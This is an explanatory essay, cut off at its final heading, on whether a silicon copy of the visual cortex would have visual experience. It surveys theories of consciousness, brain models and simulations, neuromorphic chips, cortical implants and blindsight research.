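# Would a silicon replica of the visual cortex have visual experience?

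## What is being asked?

The visual cortex is the group of areas at the back of the brain that process signals from the eyes. A silicon replica of it would be an electronic device with the same units, connections and signals. Some philosophers and neuroscientists expect that such a replica would support seeing as people experience it, while others expect that it would process light without experiencing anything. They disagree largely about whether experience depends on a brain's organisation, its living tissue, or some other physical fact about it.

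### Seeing and detecting

When a woman glances at a ripe tomato on her kitchen table, cells in her eyes and brain respond to the light, and she can soon name the tomato or reach for it. The tomato also looks some way to her: red, glossy, a little to the left. This is visual experience, what it is like to see something, and philosophers often call it phenomenal experience. A phone camera pointed at the same table also registers the light, and ordinary software can find the tomato in the picture and label it. The phone detects the tomato, meaning that it responds differently to the tomato than to the table, but few people suppose that the tomato looks any way to the phone.

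No stricter definition has won general agreement. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defines experience by example. He asks readers to consider their own visual experience of the page, and contrasts it with mental processes that lack experience, such as the low-level ones that compute an object's shape from the light on the retina. He grants that researchers agree on no measure that would show definitively whether experience is present, but he thinks clear examples are enough to identify the subject. That seems a fair way to start, but it helps less with a replica, which no one considers a clear example.

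The distinction also matters in vision science, because most of the field's models are models of detection. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brings together researchers from two rival schools. Both schools accept that the visual system estimates things like the size, distance and category of objects from a retinal image, but they disagree about how. A machine could in principle make all the same estimates, and this description leaves open whether making them comes with any experience.

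The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman (2021) takes up that leftover question in *Visual Consciousness*, a chapter of a textbook on biological and computer vision. He imagines a machine that answers a seemingly endless range of questions about an image so well that nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He describes this as passing the Turing test for vision, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for human. He then asks whether such a machine would have visual consciousness, meaning visual experience in the sense above. In an earlier draft of the chapter, *Visual consciousness*, Kreiman (2018) expects most people to say no and to call the machine a very sophisticated algorithm for getting answers out of pixels.

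The silicon replica is harder to dismiss than Kreiman's machine, which matches a person only in its answers and could be nothing like a brain inside. The replica's internal workings match those of the visual cortex, down to whatever level of detail its builders copied. In another respect the case for the replica is weaker, because a visual cortex cannot speak or move and so could not answer questions by itself.

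People, like machines, can detect something without experiencing it. Kreiman describes a patient with severe damage to one part of her visual system who could not say which way a slot was tilted but could put an envelope through it rather accurately. Something in her brain registered the tilt and guided her hand. So even when a brain processes light skilfully, its owner may not experience everything it processes.

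### From the eye to the cortex

*Visual system architecture* (Winawer and Horiguchi, 2015) traces the route of visual signals from the eyes to the cortex. The signals leave each eye along the optic nerve. Where the two nerves meet, about half the fibres cross over, so that each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the scene. Measurements in macaque monkeys suggest that roughly 90 per cent of the fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The LGN sends signals on to the primary visual cortex (V1). In each half of the brain, the LGN has about 1 million neurons and V1 about 150 million.

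V1 preserves the layout of the scene. Neighbouring points in the scene stimulate neighbouring cells in the retina, which drive neighbouring cells in V1, an arrangement called retinotopy. Early in the twentieth century, the Japanese eye doctor Tatsuji Inouye worked out the map in detail by comparing where bullets had damaged men's cortex in the Russo-Japanese War with the part of the scene each man could no longer see. The map is split down the middle, because the two halves of the scene go to different sides of the brain. It is also heavily distorted, with the central 15 degrees of the visual field taking up about half of it. Retinotopy means only that particular cells respond to particular places, not that someone inside the head looks at a picture. A camera's sensor also maps neighbouring points to neighbouring pixels, so a map alone is no sign of experience.

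Signals spread from V1 to further areas, beginning with V2 and V3, each of which has its own map of the opposite half of the scene. Brain scans can identify at least a dozen such maps in one person, and by one estimate about a quarter of the human cerebral cortex is mainly visual. A replica of V1 alone would therefore copy only a small part of the system. Many researchers sort the later areas into two streams, an upper one for motion, location and action, and a lower one for colour, form and object recognition. Winawer and Horiguchi treat this as a useful approximation, but a large bundle of fibres joins the streams, and the layout of the human maps fits three branches better than two.

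The later stages of visual processing make information about objects easier to read out. A digital photograph of a room contains the information that there is a chair in it, but extracting that information from the pixels takes a long series of computations. Kreiman points out that the same is true of the retina. He counts information as explicit when a simple linear classifier can read it out. For a chair, this means someone could tell whether one is present by adding up the cells' activity with suitable weights and checking the total against a threshold. Cells in the higher areas of the lower stream come much closer to this than cells in the retina do.

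The connections described so far run in one direction, which neuroscientists call feedforward. Lateral connections join cells within one area, so the response to one spot in the scene depends on what surrounds it. Feedback connections run from later areas to earlier ones. Signalling along either of these two kinds is called recurrent processing, and there is a great deal of it. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the synapses (the junctions between neurons) in the primate LGN carry feedback from the cortex and only 10 per cent carry input from the retina, although the retinal input drives the cells very powerfully.

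*A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex* reports that the V1 cells that send signals to V2 receive lateral input from a stretch of V1 averaging 8.7 millimetres and feedback from a stretch of V2 averaging 9.9 millimetres. The distances are similar, but each V2 cell responds to a larger part of the scene than a V1 cell does. Earlier measurements cited in the paper suggest that feedback brings in information from a region four to six times the size of the one the receiving cells themselves respond to, while lateral connections bring it in from a region two to four times the size. Federer, Ta'afua and colleagues (2021), in *Stream-specific feedback inputs to the primate primary visual cortex*, note that researchers have linked feedback to attention, prediction and context, but they call its computational role unknown.

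### Four positions

Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for experience, where functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. On this view, what makes something a pain or a thought is its role in the system, not its internal constitution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Silicon states could play such a role as well as neural states, so a functionalist expects a good enough replica to have whatever experience the original has.

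Biological naturalists hold that experience depends on causal powers of living tissue, which a replica that copies only the tissue's organisation may lack. Searle's *Consciousness* (2000) describes consciousness as a biological phenomenon caused by neurobiological processes, and Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) ties it to our nature as living organisms. The view need not rule out every artificial system. Schwitzgebel points out that Searle explicitly limited his doubts to standard digital computers.

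Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies experience with the cause-effect structure of a maximally integrated physical system. That structure is the full set of ways in which the system's parts, alone and together, constrain its own past and future states. The system's degree of integration, written Φ, depends roughly on how much its two sides affect each other across the division where they affect each other least.

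Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter have some very simple form of experience. They therefore reject the assumption with which Kreiman begins his survey of theories, that individual atoms have no experience. If panpsychism is true, the silicon already involves experience of some kind, but it is still an open question whether the replica as a whole has any, and whether that experience is anything like seeing.

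### Three questions in one

The title question contains three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

One question is whether a visual cortex could have visual experience without the rest of the brain, even if it were made of living tissue. Suppose surgeons kept a human visual cortex alive in a dish and fed it the signals that normally arrive from the thalamus, with no other brain areas to receive its output. Damage to the route through the LGN and V1 leaves people blind in part of the visual field, so this tissue matters to normal sight, but it may be far from enough to produce visual experience by itself. There is some evidence that activity in V1 can occur without matching experience. Cells in the retina and V1 follow the frames on a television screen, perhaps 60 a second, while the viewer sees no flicker. Kreiman takes this as one reason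 to look for the basis of visual experience in later areas, though it doesn't show that V1 contributes nothing.

A different question is whether the material matters if the organisation stays the same. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's organisation by the number of parts, the possible states of each part, the rules by which each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on the inputs, and the rules that determine the outputs. Any physical system whose parts follow those rules has that organisation, whatever they are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share an organisation, down to a stated level of detail, and are in corresponding states. Chalmers requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin might have the same organisation as him but would not share his experiences.

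The clearest way to ask whether the material matters is to imagine replacing only the visual cortex with silicon, as in John Searle's thought experiment about a patient who receives chips there. Because the rest of the brain is intact, this question is separate from whether an isolated visual cortex could have experience, and someone can answer yes to one and no to the other. A functionalist may accept that the patient still sees but deny that an isolated cortex sees anything, since on this view a state is a visual experience partly because of its effects on memory, speech and action, and an isolated cortex has no such effects. A biological naturalist could allow some slight experience in living tissue in a dish but deny it to a perfect silicon copy inside a patient's head.

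Another question is how anyone could find out. Neuroscientists look for the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neuronal events and mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept, such as seeing a face. In some experiments, they show a different image to each eye. The viewer sees the two images alternately, although the input hardly changes, and the researchers look for cells whose activity changes with the percept. Kreiman states the working assumptions behind this research, including that we and other animals are conscious. Researchers can't simply assume the same of a replica, because that is what is in dispute. There may well be a fact about whether the replica has visual experience even if nobody can establish it, and someone who is confident about the right theory may still have no way to test for it.

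### Conceivable and possible

Most people can imagine a replica that does everything a visual cortex does without having any experience, and they can also imagine one that sees. This doesn't settle much about whether a real replica would see, because people can coherently conceive of things that the laws of nature don't allow, such as a stone that falls upwards.

Chalmers takes it as widely accepted that experience depends on physical properties in some lawful way, and he builds his discussion on a distinction between two questions about these laws. The first is how strong they are, meaning whether they hold of logical necessity or merely happen to hold, as the law of gravity does. The second is which physical properties they involve, whether organisation, biochemistry or something else. The dispute about the replica concerns the second question. Many philosophers think it logically possible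 for an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person to lack experience, and see no conflict in also holding that any such duplicate in the real world would have it. Chalmers remarks that we can likewise make sense of a world without relativity, and that this does not refute Einstein.

Chalmers claims that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have the same experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance, and it is a claim about what the laws of nature permit. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if those laws allowed only systems made of neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and the like to be conscious. The laws might restrict which materials can have the necessary organisation. Organisation would then be all that matters for experience, but a silicon visual cortex with the right organisation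 would still be impossible.

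## What would count as a replica, and how near is one?

Nobody has yet built a silicon replica of a visual cortex, even a mouse's, but researchers have built several kinds of partial copy, which preserve different details of the original. A coarse copy might share only the layout of the cortex, such as which kinds of cell sit next to each other. A finer one would match each cell's responses, and a finer one still would produce those responses through the same connections. An even more detailed copy would include the strengths of the synapses, the chemicals that alter how cells respond, the glia, and plasticity, the lasting changes in connections through which a brain learns.

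So far, models that contain more of the cortex's machinery haven't predicted its activity better. Some of the best predictions come from programs with very little anatomy, while the largest anatomical simulations have had little testing against recordings of the cortex during vision.

### Networks trained on images

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes the weights until the network does some task well. Networks trained on photographs resemble the visual cortex in that their early layers best predict the responses of V1 and their later layers best predict those of higher areas. But the units within a layer are usually arranged only by which part of the image they respond to, whereas cells in the cortex also form elaborate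 patterns.

In 2024 a group based mainly at Stanford published a network that does form such patterns. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, started from a standard image-recognition network and gave every unit a position on a simulated flat sheet of cortex. They then trained the network to follow two rules. One is to respond alike to two altered versions of the same photograph and differently to different photographs, which requires nobody to label what the photographs show. The other is that units close together on the sheet should respond more alike than units far apart. Training reduces a single score, which measures how badly the network breaks the rules:

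total loss = task loss + 0.25 × (sum of the spatial losses in all layers)

The researchers chose 0.25 by comparing the results with real brains. The brain-like maps do not form at zero, and they deteriorate at high values. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from tuning this setting to brain data, though the researchers used the same value for both early and late areas.

Strictly speaking, the spatial rule constrains responses, although *Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense* (Ramachandran, 2024) describes it as a constraint on connections. Shorter estimated wiring between layers emerged as a side effect.

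In the layer that best matches V1, neighbouring units prefer edges at similar angles, and the preferred angles rotate around points called pinwheels, as they do in monkeys. On a measure of how smoothly the preferred angle changes across the sheet, the network scored between 0.64 and 0.83 over repeated trainings, and macaque V1 scored 0.68. The network had fewer pinwheels than macaque V1 (2.0 to 2.3 in a standard patch, against about 3.1) and a smaller share of sharply tuned units (20 to 31 per cent, against 45). A later layer developed clusters of units for faces, bodies and places, similar in number and size to those in human brain scans. It also developed clusters for objects, which the scans do not show.

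How well the network predicts recorded brain activity depends on how its units are matched to the recordings. If researchers can combine many units to predict each measured response, it does no better than networks without the spatial rule. If they must pair each unit with a single voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan, it does substantially better than the alternatives. Margalit and colleagues suspect that the first method is too permissive, because a mixture of units can imitate a neuron that no single unit resembles. The stricter test is the relevant one for a replica, since its parts have to correspond to the brain's parts, but even this test doesn't match units to individual neurons, because each voxel contains a great many of them.

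The network leaves out most of the circuit. Signals run only forwards, without the lateral and feedback connections that are plentiful in real visual cortex. It also applies the same weights at every point in the image, so changing one unit's input weights changes those of many distant units, which is biologically implausible. Its synaptic strengths come from training on photographs, not from any animal, and it has no chemistry or glia. It still produces good maps, which suggests that the cortex's layout can arise without much of its circuitry. A similar map is therefore weak evidence that the network works the way the cortex does.

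*Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the approach from still pictures to video to model MT, an area that responds to motion. But in a doctoral thesis, Cortinovis found that networks of this kind consistently fail to reproduce the organisation of the areas on the side of the visual cortex, where the layout depends on the actions associated with objects.

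### Models fitted to recordings

Researchers can train a network to predict what real neurons do, rather than training it on pictures and hoping that it comes to resemble a brain. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. They used calcium imaging, in which a protein in each neuron glows more brightly when the neuron is active.

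The team trained the central part of the model, the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. Other parts account for the direction of the mouse's gaze, the width of its pupil and whether it is running. A final step predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's outputs at one place in the image. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and fit only the other parts, which takes much less data than starting again.

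They tested the model on videos held back from training. Their score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, since a real neuron responds a little differently each time it is shown the same video. For one heavily studied mouse, the median score was between 0.58 and 0.76. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that the model captures, which is between a third and three-fifths for a typical neuron. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were unlike anything in its training. For the 11 per cent of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

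A more demanding use of such models is to generate new pictures and show them to the same living cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports experiments of this kind. The researchers recorded thousands of V1 neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, fitted a network to the responses, and used it to generate pictures that test which changes in an image leave a given cell's response unchanged.

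The model of Wang and colleagues is accurate, but at the level of neurons it does not share the cortex's organisation in Chalmers's sense. Its neurons have no effect on one another. Each gets its predicted activity from the shared core, so deleting one would not change the predictions for the others. In a mouse, the neurons' activity results from the way they excite and inhibit each other. The model also covers only excitatory neurons, in animals passively watching a screen. It lacks the exact timing of spikes, the neurons' electrical pulses, because a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and most of the recordings took about six images a second.

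The MICrONS project set out to record activity in a piece of mouse visual cortex and then map its wiring. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes something fairly close to that. After recording about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, the team cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 millionths of a millimetre thick, and photographed them with electron microscopes for about six months. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and people have corrected its errors for a subset of the neurons.

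The map includes glia and blood vessels, which nearly every working model leaves out. But it shows dead tissue at a single moment. It records each synapse's location and size, but size indicates only indirectly how strong the synapse was, and the map doesn't show how the synapse would have changed with experience. The map is also not a working simulation. Wang and colleagues trained their model without it, then found that the 512 numbers describing each neuron's responses in the model helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type, with 32 per cent accuracy compared with 9 per cent by chance. Other teams used the same numbers to predict which neurons connect. Researchers therefore have good descriptions of both the activity and the wiring in this one cubic millimetre, but no machine in which that wiring produces that activity.

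### Simulations built from anatomy

Other groups try to build that sort of machine in software. They specify neurons and connections from anatomical data, give each neuron equations for its electrical behaviour, and use a computer to calculate the resulting activity.

*Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Billeh et al., 2020) describes a model of mouse V1 built at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. The model has about 230,000 neurons, which receive signals from a simulated LGN. The team based the rules for connecting the neurons on published measurements and large surveys. These data did not determine every detail, and the team tuned the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings. They built one version with branching neurons and another that treats each neuron as a single point,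 and the two had similar distributions of firing rates. Matching firing rates is therefore a poor guide to whether a model gets the insides of the cells right.

In 2025 the Allen Institute and Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications led a simulation of the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the news site GeekWire that each neuron is modelled as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The program computes the ion flow and changing voltage in each compartment, and it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

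This is far more detail than either the Stanford network or the model fitted to mouse recordings contains, yet we learn less about vision from it. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the simulated cortex in a resting state. Arkhipov said that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond), and a very detailed representation of sensory input. Without detailed visual input, the simulation produces no responses to pictures that researchers could compare with a mouse's. Arkhipov presents the result as evidence of what computers can now handle, and warns that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

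Even a simulation as large as a human brain can leave out much of its biology. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. Its anatomy comes from brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of nearly 900,000 neurons each, on average. The scans supply the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another, and the program sets the rest using random numbers, including the strength of each synapse. To save memory, it can discard the synapses and recreate them from the same random numbers when needed. Each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The synapses never change strength, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence insufficient to set plasticity realistically across a whole brain.

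Such a program has the right number of neurons, but its wiring isn't copied from any particular brain. Neuron counts have been a poor measure of progress for some time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists an earlier simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, which it describes as a cat's visual cortex, but nobody now claims to have reproduced a cat's sight.

### Neuromorphic chips

In a supercomputer, each processor calculates the states of many simulated neurons, and the machine's parts do not have to be connected the way the neurons are. A neuromorphic chip has physical elements and connections laid out like neurons and synapses. According to some theories of consciousness, this difference is crucial.

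The best early examples copy the retina, because anatomists had already worked out its circuitry in detail. Kwabena Boahen's *Neuromorphic Microchips* (Scientific American, 2005) describes Visio1, a chip his student Kareem Zaghloul built in 2001. On the chip, voltages represent the cells' electrical activity, metal wires replace their branches, and transistors replace their synapses. When an output cell's voltage rises far enough, transistors feed current back to it, which raises the voltage further until the cell produces a spike. The chip reproduces all five layers of the retina and the responses of the four main types of output cell, which supply 90 per cent of the optic nerve's fibres. But it has only 3,600 output cells, while a human retina has nearly a million.

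The visual cortex was harder to copy. A standard theory of how V1 cells detect edges requires each cell to connect to two precisely placed groups of cells in the thalamus. Boahen's team found it daunting to lay out so many connections by hand, so they looked for a way to let a chip wire itself. Brian Taba, another of Boahen's students, built a chip called Neurotrope1, modelled on the way nerve fibres from a frog's eye find their targets in the frog's brain. Charge spreads from each active silicon neuron, as chemicals spread from living ones, and incoming connections shift towards the source.

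The team scrambled the links between the two chips and then activated random patches of the silicon retina several thousand times. The targets of neighbouring retinal cells ended up half as far apart as at the start, though still not side by side. Neurotrope1 therefore has a form of plasticity that the mouse and human simulations lack. Because metal wires cannot move, the chip changes its connections by editing a table of addresses that determines where each spike goes.

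Later systems are much larger but in some ways copy the brain less literally. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but each of its processor cores updates many neurons one after another. Neither Hala Point nor Boahen's chips reproduce the measured wiring of any animal's visual cortex.

### Electronic neurons in a living circuit

Philosophers have imagined replacing a brain bit by bit with silicon, which would require parts that can exchange signals with living cells. Experiments on lobsters have come closest to this. A small group of neurons near a lobster's stomach produces a steady rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles, and biologists can identify each neuron in the group.

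*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000) describes an electronic neuron, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls in the same kinds of bursts as one of these cells. Szücs and colleagues connected it to living neurons through an artificial synapse of adjustable strength, so that each influenced the other. When they isolated some of the living neurons from the rest of their network, the normal rhythm broke down, and adding the electronic neuron restored it.

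The electronic neuron copied the cell's pattern of firing and one kind of electrical connection. It did not release or respond to the chemicals that lobster neurons use, and it did not grow or repair itself, but none of this was necessary for keeping a rhythm. The experiment involved only a handful of cells, and it doesn't show that a silicon part could replace a neuron in every respect. Whether that is possible even in principle is disputed. The experiment also doesn't show anything about experience, since no one knows whether this circuit has any.

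### Implants in the visual cortex

Some blind people already have electronic devices in their visual cortex and report seeing something when the devices are on. These devices don't do the job that a silicon visual cortex would do.

In one of the most detailed studies, *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (2021), Fernández and colleagues implanted a small grid of 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a completely blind 57-year-old for six months. Small currents produced phosphenes, which are spots of light seen without any light entering the eye. When the researchers stimulated through several electrodes at once, the participant could tell different patterns apart and identify some letters.

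Orion, a device from the American company Second Sight, has 60 electrodes that lie on the surface of the cortex instead of piercing it. Six blind people received it in an early trial. Phosphenes from surface electrodes do not simply combine into a picture. Beauchamp and colleagues found in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans* (2020) that people recognised letters much more readily when the current moved across the cortex as if tracing the letter.

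The most publicised device is Blindsight, from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. (Neuroscientists also use the word "blindsight" for the ability of some people with damage to V1 to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.) A camera on a pair of glasses would send signals to an implant, which would stimulate the visual cortex through thin, flexible electrodes. In March 2025 Musk said that a first person would receive it by the end of that year (Clubic, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*), but that did not happen. On 3 December 2026 he wrote that the first implant was coming "soon". Up to November, the company had reported no human implantation, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026).

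The published evidence for Neuralink's Blindsight implant comes from monkeys. When the implant stimulated their visual cortex, they moved their eyes as if towards something they had seen. American regulators gave Blindsight "breakthrough device" status in September 2024, which speeds up their review but does not authorise a human trial. They cleared a large Neuralink trial in November 2026, but it is for a different implant that lets paralysed people control computers (*Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare*, 2026).

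Musk expects the first users to see something like early video-game graphics, with much sharper vision to follow. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Νέο «θαύμα» από τον Μασκ και την Neuralink* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, cites 2024 research from the University of Washington that casts doubt on this, partly because an electrode in the cortex doesn't produce a neat dot like a pixel. Better models of the cortex may help. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers matched sites in a network of the Stanford type to electrodes in monkeys' visual cortex, then used the network to help decide where to stimulate.

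Even a perfect implant of this kind would not show that silicon has visual experience. The electronics replace the eye, the optic nerve and the LGN, and send signals to living cortex, which does the rest of the processing. Musk says the device needs an intact visual cortex to work. Pressing gently on a closed eyelid can also produce a spot of light, which shows that something can cause a visual experience without having one. Testing the silicon would require a device that takes over work cortical neurons now do and passes the results to the rest of the brain, as the electronic neuron did for the lobster's stomach. No one has done that with a human visual cortex.

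## Would a visual cortex on its own see anything?

If a living visual cortex would see nothing when kept in a dish and given its usual signals from the thalamus, an isolated silicon copy would presumably see nothing either, and the silicon would not be the reason. Nobody has done the experiment, but there is some indirect evidence from people and monkeys who have lost part of the visual cortex, and from children whose surgeons have disconnected a large part of the cortex from the rest of the brain.

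### Blindsight

Damage to V1 on one side of the brain usually leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, even if their eyes are healthy. Some of these people have blindsight, and respond correctly to things in the blind half that they deny seeing. Early hints came from war veterans who could sometimes detect moving things in the blind half but not still ones, as Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) recount in *The nature of blindsight*.

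DB was the patient who made the condition famous. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light in the blind half of DB's visual field and asked him to guess where it was. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his guesses matched the light's position only weakly when he answered by moving his eyes, but very clearly when he pointed with a finger, especially if the stimulus was large. He also scored well above chance at telling an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. He reported no visual experience of any of these stimuli.

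Another patient, GY, suffered damage to his visual cortex in a traffic accident when he was young. In *Parameters affecting conscious versus unconscious visual discrimination*, Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie (1995) studied how people with such damage can tell stimuli apart in the blind half of the visual field without any experience of seeing them. In some conditions GY reports something but denies that it is sight: "it is more an awareness but you don't see it". Researchers call it type 1 blindsight when a patient reports no awareness at all, and type 2 when the patient reports a feeling like GY's.

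Derrien and colleagues describe a third condition, which they call blindsense. Patients with blindsense can report fairly accurately that they felt something appear in the blind half of their visual field, but they do no better than chance when they have to choose between two answers about it. Half the patients in one group showed this pattern, though researchers still dispute whether blindsense is a separate condition.

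Blindsight is possible because some visual signals reach the later visual areas without passing through V1. Some travel directly from the LGN to MT, the motion area, and others take an older route through the midbrain and another part of the thalamus. In a study of 17 patients with damage to V1, everyone who had blindsight had an intact connection from the LGN to MT. Part of the visual cortex therefore keeps working in an awake person with an otherwise largely intact brain who reports seeing nothing or almost nothing.

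### What the monkeys could do

Monkeys without V1 can do even more. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls a rhesus monkey called Helen, whose V1 Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed completely blind until Humphrey began offering her treats for trying to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light to touch it. Seven years later she was running around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts, though she couldn't say whether she saw them.

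Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig had shown that monkeys with damage to V1 could find a light in the affected half of the visual field when every trial contained one. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997) tested whether such monkeys would also report that a light was there. Three monkeys learned to touch a light if one appeared and to make a different response if none did. When a clearly visible light appeared in the affected half, all three responded as if there had been no light.

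Critics pointed out that the earlier work had run the two tasks months apart, with different displays. It also hadn't compared the results with responses to faint lights in the healthy half of the visual field, where normal vision might produce the same mismatch. The monkeys might also simply have been reluctant to report a light. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, addressed these points by giving two macaques both tasks in the same session, with identical targets. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, the monkey had to keep its eyes still when no target appeared.

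To compare the tasks, suppose the monkey really locates the target on a share *p* of the forced-choice trials and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so:

forced-choice score = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and therefore *p* = 2 × score − 1

In the affected half, the monkeys scored 93.8 and 92.4 per cent on the forced-choice task. If they had noticed targets equally often in the yes-no task, they would have looked at about 88 and 85 per cent of them, but they looked at only 51 and 58 per cent. With faint targets in the healthy half, both monkeys did about as well on the yes-no task as their forced-choice scores predicted, so the mismatch came from the missing V1 and not from the faintness of the signal.

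Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a target appeared, which let them separate the monkeys' ability to detect it from their willingness to report one when unsure. The difference between the tasks remained. But the monkeys still detected targets in the yes-no task better than chance, and they were answering to earn juice rather than to describe their experience. The researchers infer that the monkeys are like GY, so the conclusion about the monkeys' experience can be no firmer than the conclusion about his.

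### Unconscious vision or faint vision?

The conclusion about GY is disputed. On one view, blindsight is conscious vision of very poor quality. A person asked "did you see anything?" has to decide how strong an impression counts as seeing. Someone who has lost half their vision may set that threshold very high and say no to faint but real impressions. The threshold doesn't matter in a forced-choice task, because the person has to pick an answer anyway.

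The best evidence for this comes from a patient, GR. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in her. They then let her rate her experience on a scale with several steps instead of answering yes or no. According to *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, GR did no better than chance when she chose the lowest step, "nothing seen", and was accurate only when she reported at least a weak experience. In healthy people, magnetic pulses to the back of the head produced the same pattern.

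GY's results are harder to explain in this way. Azzopardi and Cowey found that he was more sensitive to stimuli in forced-choice tasks than in yes-no tasks, on a measure designed to be unaffected by how readily he said yes. In another test, researchers asked him to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example to say "right" when an arrow pointed left. People can usually do this with things they consciously see. GY could give the correct answer without awareness, but he performed at chance when he had to reverse it. His brain evidently could use the information for one response but not for the other. A very faint experience might be similarly hard to use, however, so this test isn't conclusive either.

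Evidence on the other side also comes from GY himself. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), a study of his behaviour and brain activity, reports that his ability to tell stimuli apart went along with his awareness of them. Results can also depend as much on the measure used as on the patient. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested a woman who had lost all of her left V1, and got different answers when they asked about her experience in different ways.

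Derrien and colleagues think both sides are partly right, because patients fall along a spectrum and the same patient's place on it changes from task to task. That seems the most reasonable reading of the mixed results. It also means we can't assume an isolated visual cortex has experience just because it processes images well. But blindsight can't show that isolated cortex lacks experience, since these patients have lost V1 and kept the rest of the brain, the reverse of the tissue in the dish.

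### Is anyone aware of activity in V1?

Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued in 1995 that visual experience does not happen in V1, although blindsight might suggest that it does. They thought people need V1 to see normally but are never directly aware of activity in it. Part of their argument was that V1 in monkeys has no direct connections to the frontal areas that plan actions. They supposed that whatever people are visually aware of must be directly available to those areas.

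Two findings support their conclusion. V1 cells follow the flicker of a television, which viewers don't notice. And Kreiman reports that when each eye is shown a different image, only a small fraction of cells in the early visual areas follow the viewer's changing experience, while most cells in the higher areas do.

These findings show that much of V1's activity goes unexperienced, but not that all of it does. Some V1 cells might contribute to experience while their neighbours only pass on signals about the flicker. The anatomical argument also assumes that experience must be directly available for planning, which is one of the main things theorists disagree about.

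Evidence from brain damage is mixed on whether V1 contributes directly to visual experience. If V1 were only a relay, like the optic nerve, signals that reached later areas by other routes should produce fairly normal experience. In blindsight they don't, which counts against Crick and Koch, although the other routes may simply carry too weak a signal. But if GY has some genuine visual awareness, later areas can support it without V1, as Crick and Koch would expect. V2 does not seem to be essential either, since removing it causes no major loss of visual awareness. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect experience in an isolated V1. A whole isolated visual cortex is a better candidate, but the theories make quite different predictions about it.

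### What each theory expects

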